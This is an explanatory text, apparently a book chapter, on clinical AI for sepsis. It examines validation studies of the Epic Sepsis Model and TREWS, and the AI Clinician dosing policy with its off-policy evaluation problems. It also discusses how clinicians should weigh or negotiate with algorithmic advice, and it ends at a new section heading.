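The best-known alert in the United States is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals. Epic built the first version using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. The software calculates a score between 0 and 100 from each patient's record every 15 or 20 minutes.

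The first version is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in the record a weight. In an invented example, a patient starts with 1 to 99 odds of sepsis, a probability of 1 per cent. A fast heartbeat doubles the odds, a fever multiplies them by 2.5 and low blood pressure multiplies them by 3. A patient with all three has odds of 15 to 99, a probability of 13 per cent. The Leeds program also multiplied numbers, but it derived each one from a separate count. A regression estimates all its weights at once, so it does not double-count two signs that usually occur together.

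Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

### The Michigan validation of 2021

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 27,697 patients at the Michigan hospital. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis during 2,552 of those stays. The following table uses the published totals.

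| Wong and colleagues (2021) | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The software missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of the stays it flagged involved no sepsis. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

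Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics in 660 of the 843 cases that the software caught. An alert might have helped in the other 183, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that clinicians also treated 60 per cent of the missed cases in time. Overall, clinicians gave timely antibiotics in about 66 per cent of sepsis cases, while the software flagged 33 per cent. This does not support the idea that the software did better than clinicians, though the comparison is rough because doctors give antibiotics for many infections without sepsis and the study did not count their false alarms.

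Alerts can also repeat for the same patient. According to Healthcare Innovation, staff who reassessed a patient every time the score crossed the threshold would evaluate 109 patients for each case of sepsis.

Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients that associated its system with a 4 per cent reduction in sepsis deaths.

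### TREWS and the patients whose alerts got a quick response

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a better reputation. At one hospital, it replaced an alert that appeared whenever a patient had at least two general signs of inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study based on interviews with 20 TREWS users. TREWS uses machine learning instead. It tells clinicians which factors triggered an alert, according to the American Medical Association in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, and they can then confirm or dismiss it.

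Roy Adams and colleagues published the main study of the alert's effect on patients in 2022. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, summarises the results for 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had an adjusted mortality 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients, a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would save about one life for every 30 patients.

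But patients in both groups of the study had alerts. In the comparison group, clinicians had dismissed the alerts, confirmed them later or never addressed them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a comment from October 2026, calls the study a trial, although nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow response.

A hypothetical example shows how such a comparison can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 patients have typical sepsis and 10 per cent die, another 1,000 have confusing symptoms and 25 per cent die, and the speed of the response makes no difference. If clinicians promptly confirm 80 per cent of the typical cases and 40 per cent of the confusing ones, 180 of the 1,200 patients with a prompt response will die, or 15 per cent. Among the other 800, 170 will die, or 21 per cent. The alert would appear to save lives even though it had no effect.

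Roy Adams and colleagues adjusted for patients' symptoms and severity of illness, which removes this error to the extent that the medical record shows what made a case confusing. Other differences are harder to adjust for. A short-staffed ward may be slow to respond to alerts and slow to provide other care. A doctor who already suspects sepsis may confirm the alert while ordering antibiotics they would have ordered without it.

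Even if the benefit is real, we can learn little from it about deferring to alerts, because the clinicians who promptly confirmed an alert agreed with it. The comparison group includes both clinicians who thought the alert was wrong and those who had not yet looked at it.

### Different patients

Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) tried to use TREWScore, an earlier score for septic shock, at a Dutch hospital. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, they report difficulties with the patients, the definition of the outcome and the predictors. The Epic model had all three problems.

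Sepsis is harder to recognise in some groups of patients than in others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a study of nine hospitals in which the first version of the Epic model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A high heart rate stands out in an otherwise healthy 30-year-old with an infected cut, but many patients on a cancer ward have a high heart rate for reasons other than sepsis.

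A hospital's own patients can also change. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in alerts* reports that daily alerts rose by 43 per cent at the start of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Many of the remaining patients were sicker, so the extra alerts were not necessarily false, but nurses still had to answer them. Michigan Medicine paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

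A sepsis model can also score well overall because many of the patients were easy to classify. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of the Epic model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and found an AUROC of 0.89. In more than two-thirds of these visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The lower figure is the relevant one for a doctor assessing a patient ill enough to admit.

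### Different definitions of sepsis

Epic built the first version of its tool to predict sepsis as recorded in hospital billing codes. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that hospitals and departments bill differently. Billing codes also do not show when sepsis began, and Epic used the time when clinicians intervened as the onset. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers considered Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise and of little clinical meaning, though they did not think its analysis was wrong.

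Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition matters by applying three to the same visits:

- Sepsis-3, common in research, requires signs of organ dysfunction in a patient for whom doctors have ordered cultures and antibiotics.
- SEP-1, which American hospitals use to report the quality of their care, requires two general signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction.
- The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance, requires organ dysfunction and a longer course of antibiotics.

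| Dutta and colleagues | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but a larger share of its alerts was correct under Sepsis-3, because more patients meet that definition. A vendor could truthfully quote an AUROC of 0.94 or a positive predictive value of 5.9 per cent for the same software at the same hospitals.

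### Predictors that reflect treatment

The first version also used antibiotic orders to calculate its score. Suppose an antibiotic order multiplies the odds of sepsis by four in the invented model above. The estimated risk for the patient with a fast heartbeat, fever and low blood pressure would rise from 13 per cent to 38 per cent as soon as a doctor ordered antibiotics. If the threshold were 20 per cent, the alert would appear only after the doctor had begun treatment. A study that counted this alert as a success would credit the software with the doctor's suspicion, a problem researchers call label leakage.

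Kamran and colleagues measured the effect at the Michigan hospital, using 77,582 stays between 2018 and 2020. They calculated the model's accuracy from all its scores, then from scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and finally from scores before clinicians had placed any order that suggested they suspected it. These orders were for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when organs lack oxygen.

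| Scores counted by Kamran and colleagues | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Any model would show some of this decline, since early scores draw on less information, but an AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, clinicians had taken one of these steps before the patient met the criteria.

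A clinician who does not suspect sepsis has usually ordered none of these tests or treatments, so the last row of the table is the relevant one for deciding whether to defer to the alert. The first version's accuracy came largely from patients in whom clinicians already suspected sepsis, and it provided almost no useful information about the others.

### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data, and unlike the first version, it does not rely on antibiotic orders. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

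*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had retrained it. To compare the sites, the researchers used the threshold at each site that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Second version, Wong and colleagues (2026) | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
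|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |

The second version did better than the first at every site and on every measure. It also kept most of its accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate. Several hours' warning could help a patient whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis.

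Alert thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one cannot copy another's. Michigan missed 40 per cent of cases at a threshold of 14, and would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37. The software gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Including them lowers the share of cases the software caught there from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent.

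The positive predictive values also overstate how useful the alerts are to a nurse, because they count an alert as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay, even days afterwards. If only sepsis within the next 12 hours counted, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 paper, criticises most earlier studies of such models for not validating them comprehensively.

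Dutta and colleagues also checked for label leakage and concluded that the second version's performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. But under Sepsis-3, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores that followed the first lactate order, although it held up when they removed those that followed orders for cultures or antibiotics. In Kamran's study, lactate was the first sign of suspicion in almost half of the cases.

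Neither study measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44 per cent after a hospital introduced alerts from the Epic model. However, Cull and colleagues identified cases from billing codes, and alerts may lead staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved nobody. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die in one year. If the next year brings the same number of cases and deaths, but staff also diagnose 50 mild cases and one of those patients dies, the death rate falls from 20 to 14 per cent.

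### What a hospital would have to measure

A hospital that wants its staff to defer to the software would first need to test it on its own patients, with the scores hidden from staff. Mass General Brigham, the health system in Dutta's study, did this from March to August 2024. Hiding the scores matters because Sepsis-3 requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. A visible alert can prompt both orders, which helps the patient meet the definition used to judge whether the alert was correct.

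The hospital should settle on a definition of sepsis before it looks at the results, and have doctors review a sample of records, including some from patients with neither an alert nor a diagnosis. It should count only scores from before clinicians acted, and report results separately for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care. In Dutta's study, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

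None of this would show who is right when the software and the clinician disagree. To find out, the hospital would need to have clinicians record whether they suspect sepsis before they see the score, then calculate what proportion of the patients flagged only by the software had it. Kamran's last figure, 5 per cent, is a rough estimate of that proportion for the first version. By the threshold rule from the Copenhagen case, acting on such an alert is worthwhile if the benefit to a patient with sepsis is more than 19 times the harm to a patient without it. Examining the patient would probably meet that threshold and a blood test might, but antibiotics and a large volume of fluid need stronger justification.

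To learn whether alerts help patients, the hospital could randomise which patients or wards get them, much as the Copenhagen trial randomised calls, and compare deaths, time to antibiotics and unnecessary treatment between the groups. It would also have to repeat its checks when its patient population or the software changed.

### The patient with a dialysis catheter

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case in which staff treated an alert as an order. Adam Hart, a nurse at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start fluids. The protocol called for a large dose of fluids, according to Manila Bulletin's *As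 AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*.

Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing. They could not remove excess fluid, and he warned that it could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

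This kind of flag looks the same whether the patient's estimated risk is just above the threshold or far above it. The protocol specifies a treatment for flagged patients, and a senior colleague instructs the bedside clinician to give it. The clinician is told to give fluids, for example, but not that the patient's chance of sepsis is perhaps one in five.

The protocol may still be right for most patients. Suppose that fluids bring 9 units of benefit to a patient with sepsis and 1 unit of harm to a patient without it. Fluids are then worthwhile when the probability of sepsis is above 10 per cent (1 ÷ (1 + 9)), so an alert that is right 20 per cent of the time is enough to justify them. If failing kidneys add 5 units of harm whether or not the patient has sepsis, the benefit falls to 4, the harm rises to 6, and the threshold rises to 60 per cent. If they add 9 units or more, fluids bring no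 net benefit even to a patient who certainly has sepsis.

Hart could therefore object to the treatment even if the alert was right. The dialysis catheter made sepsis more likely, because it can let bacteria into the blood. But his objection was that the catheter changed what the treatment would do, whereas Meehl's broken leg changes the prediction. Even the most thorough validation of the software as a predictor of sepsis would not have answered that objection.

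This account comes from Hart, and the hospital declined to comment. The doctor's decision suggests that Hart's concern was reasonable, but nobody can know what the fluids would have done. If Hart had been wrong and no doctor had been nearby, his refusal could have delayed treatment for a woman whose blood pressure was already dangerously low.

### The case for protocols and the case against

Most patients the software flags have no dialysis catheter, and for them a protocol saves time because a nurse can begin treatment without finding a doctor and persuading them that the patient is seriously ill. A protocol also guards against the overconfident overrides that Dawes, Faust and Meehl described, such as skipping treatment because the patient looks well.

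Some trials suggest that alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68 per cent of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine learning alerts, compared with about 60 per cent under usual care. Only three of the review's 11 studies, including this trial, looked beyond the accuracy of the software.

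A randomised trial of Epic's early warning system in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland also found that patients received antibiotics sooner. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* reports that patients did better and that harmful treatment, such as too much fluid, did not increase. The article is an interview with an Epic employee, but the researchers worked for MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University. An alert that makes many errors can still help if it brings someone to the bedside sooner and that person uses their judgement.

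Protocols cause more trouble when they leave no room for judgement. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not account for her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an exception. Such a rule makes it easier to follow a false alert than to question it. Hospitals also have a reason to prefer overtreatment because, as Kamran and colleagues note, American quality measures reward early treatment of sepsis.

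False alerts also take nurses away from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false, but staff had to evaluate each one. Staff may stop responding to alerts when nobody enforces a response. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

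A protocol can set different requirements for different steps. It could require a nurse to see the patient within minutes of an alert, measure vital signs and take blood, since these steps do little harm if the alert is false. Before fluids, it could require a short check for kidney failure, heart failure and any other listed reason for caution. A nurse who found one would call a doctor immediately, and the doctor would have to decide within a few minutes whether to give fluids. Hart's patient got that decision only because a doctor happened to overhear the argument. If the hospital also recorded each refusal and what happened to the patient, it could learn how often its nurses were right and add missing exceptions to the protocol.

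## AI advice on fluids and vasopressors in intensive care

Intensive care doctors face the choice in Hart's case, between fluids and dopamine, many times a day. Fluids raise blood pressure by filling the blood vessels, while vasopressors such as dopamine and norepinephrine tighten them. Excess fluid can end up in the lungs, as Hart feared, and vasopressors can disturb heart rhythm.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) summarises the usual guideline, which is to give about 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight (about two litres for a 70-kilogram patient), then add vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. Researchers have not settled whether starting vasopressors earlier would be better, and the guideline leaves room for judgement in patients with heart or kidney disease.

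In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented software that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors every four hours. Unlike a sepsis alert, the AI Clinician is meant for patients already known to be ill. Its developers estimated that its recommendations were better than doctors' own decisions, but no doctor had yet used its advice to treat a patient.

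### Learning doses from past records

The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 intensive care stays at one Boston hospital. Its developers divided each stay into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 48 variables, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and the treatments given so far. They then used reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of actions that leads to the best final result. It needs three ingredients:

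- A *state* summarises the patient's condition. A clustering program sorted the four-hour records into 750 groups of similar patients.
- An *action* is a pair of doses. With five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, there were 25 possible actions.
- A *reward* scores the result. A patient who survived earned 100 points and a patient who died lost 100.

The software counted how often each action in each state led to each possible next state. In an invented example, a patient with low blood pressure can move to a better state, where 90 per cent of patients survive, or a worse one, where 50 per cent do. In the records, fluids led to the better state 60 per cent of the time and vasopressors 75 per cent. Expected survival is 74 per cent with fluids (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50) and 80 per cent with vasopressors, so the software recommends vasopressors.

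The chance of survival from the next state depends on the doses given there. The software therefore starts with arbitrary doses, calculates the value of every state, switches each state to the pair of doses with the highest value, and repeats these last two steps until no switch brings an improvement. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a pair of doses to every state. As a precaution, the developers let the software choose only among doses that doctors had given fairly often in the same state.

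The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had used. At the hospitals where the developers later tested it, patients had been on vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30 per cent.

### Estimating results that nobody observed

The test covered 79,073 stays at other American hospitals. On the scale from −100 to 100, the policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. Imperial College London, where several of the developers worked, announced the result in Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, which states that the system "was found to predict the best treatment strategy".

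That wording turns an estimate into a finding. The records show what happened to patients on the doses they received, and nobody can look up what would have happened on other doses. To fill the gap, Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble the policy. Each patient's weight is the product, over all the steps, of

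(probability that the policy gives this dose) / (probability that doctors give this dose).

The policy's estimated value is the average result for all patients, using these weights.

Suppose the policy recommends vasopressors at two steps in a row, and doctors give them to one in five such patients each time. Only about 4 in every 100 patients will have received them at both steps, and the estimate of survival under the policy depends almost entirely on those four. The estimate would be 75 per cent if three of them survived and 100 per cent if all four did.

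A full 72-hour record has 18 steps. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, independently at each step, they would match it throughout for only about one patient in 262,000. The developers adjusted the calculation so that a single departure did not exclude a patient, but each departure still cut the patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, if the adjustment treated all other doses alike. In practice, agreement at one step is not independent of agreement at the others. Doctors may match the policy for three days when a stable patient needs neither treatment, but that patient would probably have survived anyway.

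The published figures are a further reason for caution. The calculation reduced the final reward by 1 per cent for each step after the first, so a survivor with a full 72-hour record scored about 84 points. In the test hospitals, 16.4 per cent of patients died, which corresponds to a score of about 57 and fits the estimate for the doctors. If all records were full length, the policy's score of 84.5 would correspond to almost no deaths. Survivors with shorter records could score higher, so some deaths are possible, but no more than about 8 in 100 patients.

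If the estimate were right, better dosing of two existing treatments, fluids and vasopressors, would have prevented at least half of all deaths. Komorowski and colleagues themselves noted that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed. The estimate seems more likely to have relied on a few patients who were going to survive anyway.

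The developers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, and rose as the doses differed more from them. This pattern could appear even if the recommended doses were no better than the others. A patient whose blood pressure keeps falling will receive increasing doses of vasopressor, eventually far above the typical range, and is also more likely to die. A doctor may also hold back treatment from a very frail patient for reasons that the 48 variables do not capture.

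### Criticisms and the developers' response

Jeter (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, challenged the result and complained that such research faced relatively little oversight. The main criticisms of early systems for recommending sepsis treatment, as summarised by Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, were that they sometimes recommended nonsensical actions and systematically undertreated patients with more severe sepsis.

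Undertreatment is an expected error when a system learns from past records. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, many of whom die, so high doses can appear harmful. Sorting patients into 750 states reduces this problem only if patients in the same state are equally ill.

Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, since those decisions no longer aimed at survival and would have skewed the software's recommendations. They also restricted its choice to common doses, which ruled out the strangest recommendations, although a dose that is common for a given patient state can still be wrong for a particular patient in that state. They acknowledged that the software had used some laboratory results before doctors would have received them, and called for prospective trials.

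After several researchers had reviewed the AI Clinician, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) published a more detailed account of it in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. More detail can clarify the method, but it cannot show how patients would fare if clinicians followed the model's advice. Newer models have the same problem, because their developers also have to estimate results from records of patients treated without that advice.

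In 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician had not yet been prospectively evaluated in a clinical setting. In their February 2026 paper, they wrote that hospitals had adopted none of the systems of this type that they discussed, because of concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts make decisions. Most of what is known about how clinicians use the advice comes from experiments in which they made treatment decisions for patients on paper.

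### Ignoring, trusting or negotiating

For the 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records from the same Boston hospital and showed its advice to 24 intensive care clinicians. Each clinician thought aloud while making decisions about four real patients from the records. They saw no advice for the first patient, a recommendation alone for the second, a recommendation with the main features behind it for the third, and a ranked list of alternatives for the fourth. The researchers picked cases where the software's advice differed from common practice.

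Clinicians chose the same changes to both fluids and vasopressors as the software in 33 per cent of decisions when they had not seen its advice, and in about 42 per cent when they had. They rated the advice as more useful when it came with an explanation, but did not follow it more often. With only 24 decisions in each condition, the study could not measure such effects precisely.

In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and two accepted at least part of it every time. Three either followed it completely or rejected it, depending on how sure they were. Twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might accept the fluid and refuse the vasopressor, change a dose, or give the fluid first and wait to see whether the vasopressor was necessary.

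Some clinicians had good reasons to object. One participant compared a recommended dose of 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". The software's dose levels came from dividing up all past four-hour periods, and patients had received little fluid in most of them. Eleven participants wanted to examine the patient further, for example by using ultrasound or by raising the legs to see whether more blood returning to the heart helped. The software had no access to such tests.

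Other objections were weaker. Several clinicians dismissed early vasopressors because the guideline starts with fluids, but such software is meant to help answer open questions like whether to start vasopressors earlier. Others judged the advice by how closely it matched their own habits.

### Advice as a prompt to think again

In the February 2026 study, Sivaraman and colleagues examined how pieces of information from AI change clinicians' reasoning, whether or not the clinicians accept a recommendation. The researchers observed six intensive care teams on rounds, then gave four complex cases to 25 fellows (doctors completing their specialist training). Each fellow decided one case without AI and three with different AI displays. The displays combined eight kinds of information, including risk scores, unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan.

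Mentioning an option could lead fellows to consider it. One patient was a man in his seventies whose lungs were getting worse, possibly because of too much fluid. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display that mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, 12 considered giving them and 9 of those gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them.

The information could also lead clinicians to conclude the opposite of what it seemed to suggest. For another patient, one display flagged a history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluids. Four of the five fellows who saw it checked her other results, decided that the old problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. A count of how often clinicians follow advice would miss this kind of influence. The study did not score the decisions, so it is not known whether these changes would have helped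 the patients.

### Good and poor advice compared

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment from late 2025 that did score physicians' decisions. It used a different model, which finds the 100 most similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. The researchers first estimated the model's value on 6,928 patients by weighted importance sampling. The model did better than the doctors overall, but appeared to do worse for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. The estimates for these two groups were too uncertain to show that the model was worse than the doctors, but its performance relative to theirs was significantly weaker than for other patients.

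The model's advice matched the doctors' vasopressor decisions 90.5 per cent of the time, which means much of it repeated usual practice. The two differed more often in complex cases. As with the alerts in Copenhagen, the overall figure gives little information about the cases where they differed.

The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases each. Five experienced specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the model's output, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case. Physicians received one of three kinds of advice, except on one randomly chosen case, where they received none.

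| Sivaraman and colleagues (October 2026) | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice, but a single recommendation produced significantly better decisions than a list of options to avoid. The researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians' independent judgement, but some physicians found the lists confusing or unhelpful.

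The AI's recommended treatment was optimal less than a third of the time, yet physicians who saw it did at least as well as those without advice. To find out how, Sivaraman and colleagues separated cases with good advice from those with poor advice. They also counted "adjacent" plans, which differed from the advice by one step in either the fluid or vasopressor decision.

| Physicians' choices | Advice | Without AI | With AI |
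|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended treatment | Good and poor | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| A plan adjacent to the recommendation | Good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| A plan adjacent to the recommendation | Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |
| One of the options to consider | Good | 29.7% | 57.2% |
| One of the options to consider | Poor | 1.8% | 17.8% |
| One of the options to avoid | Poor | 15.5% | 4.1% |

Physicians moved from nearby plans to the single recommendation when it was good, but tended to choose a nearby plan when it was poor. In the poor-advice cases, nearby plans were much more often optimal than plans further away. The increase in nearby plans under poor advice could be due to chance, but the difference between physicians' responses to good and poor advice was statistically significant.

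However, the physicians did not reliably detect bad advice. The increase in exact agreement with the recommendation was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. The last row of the table covers cases where the software wrongly warned against good treatments, and physicians then chose those treatments less often.

The researchers added the analysis of adjacent plans after collecting the data, and it covers only six cases. Choosing a nearby plan worked because the best treatment was often close to the poor recommendation. It would not work if the software were badly wrong. The scoring also favours established opinion, because a recommended treatment that was better than any the specialists believed in would have counted as poor advice.

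### Deference without an outcome record

A hospital cannot check a dosing recommendation the way it can check a diagnosis of a blocked artery against an angiogram. By the standard used for the earlier cases, the AI Clinician has no track record, only an estimate of what its record would be. The second step of the argument for deference treats a track record as evidence about the patient, so it does not apply here. Clinicians therefore have much weaker reason to defer to such advice than to a well-validated diagnosis.

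The doctor's own plan may also have little evidence behind it. One experienced clinician in the February study called their specialised unit "an evidence-free zone". In the experiment with 228 physicians, those without advice chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case, and fewer than half of their decisions were optimal. Trials and observational studies support some of the early steps in treating sepsis, but later decisions, such as how to withdraw support as a patient recovers, depend more on habit. A doctor who rejects the software's advice because no trial supports it should also check whether their own plan has been tested in a trial.

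One advantage of usual practice is that its results are known. A hospital can count how many patients die under its doctors' care, but nobody knows how many would die if the doctors followed the software's policy. This is a good reason not to require a whole unit to follow the software, but it is less helpful to an individual doctor, who usually has no measured record of their own results.

If a doctor is undecided between two acceptable plans, even weak evidence can be a reasonable basis for choosing one. One clinician in the 2023 study accepted a recommendation to give vasopressors because it was "a coin toss anyway". The doctor should still consider which way the software tends to err. Critics say such systems undertreat severe sepsis, so advice to reduce treatment for a very sick patient deserves less weight than advice to watch that patient more closely.

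### Adjusting part of the way

Many clinicians in these studies only partly followed the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues regarded negotiation as the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians saw a range of reasonable treatments and could override parts of the advice for specific reasons. The researchers also acknowledged that negotiation might make decisions less consistent. Whether partial adjustment is defensible depends on what the clinician adjusts.

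When a doctor and the software disagree about the amount of a single treatment, choosing an amount between the two can be sound. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient needs 1,000 millilitres of fluid and the software recommends 400. If both are unbiased estimates of the best dose with independent errors, the most accurate weighted average weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared typical error. If the typical error is 300 millilitres for the doctor and 600 for the software, the doctor's estimate gets four times the weight, and the combined dose is 880 millilitres. Nobody has measured the typical error of the AI Clinician, however, so a doctor using it would have to guess how far to move towards its recommendation.

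Compromising works less well when the doctor and the software disagree about what is wrong with the patient. If the doctor thinks blood pressure is low because the patient needs fluid, and the software recommends a vasopressor, half a dose of each might leave the pressure too low whichever is right. The doctor would do better to find out which explanation is correct, perhaps by raising the patient's legs.

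Accepting half of a recommendation is also a problem because the AI Clinician estimates the value of fluid and vasopressor doses as a pair. If it recommends very little fluid together with a vasopressor, a doctor who accepts the small amount of fluid but refuses the drug may leave the patient with almost no treatment. The software's estimate for each pair also assumes that later doses will follow its policy. A doctor who follows the policy in the morning and returns to normal practice at noon may have good reasons, but cannot cite the estimate to support that plan.

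Changing the order of treatments is often easier to defend. Several clinicians wanted to give fluid, reassess the patient within an hour or two, and start a vasopressor if the patient had not responded. The response provides information that was unavailable to both the doctor and the software at the start. The model in the experiment with 228 physicians could not recommend such a plan because its list of actions contained no conditional treatments. For a woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53, the share of physicians who chose a conditional vasopressor plan was 24 percentage points higher with the recommendation than without it. If the fluid fails, waiting prolongs her low blood pressure, so the doctor should decide in advance when to stop waiting.

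Partial adjustment also makes a trial harder to run. Clinicians told Sivaraman and colleagues in 2023 that they would want rigorous evidence before trusting the software, and several suggested a randomised trial. But if doctors in the trial follow only parts of the advice, the results will reflect a mixture of the advice and their own decisions, not the policy the developers evaluated. Researchers would need to record each doctor's view before the advice appeared, as in a test of sepsis alerts. If they also recorded the advice and the final treatment, they could at least see which changes the advice had caused.

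## Language models as advisers in the emergency department

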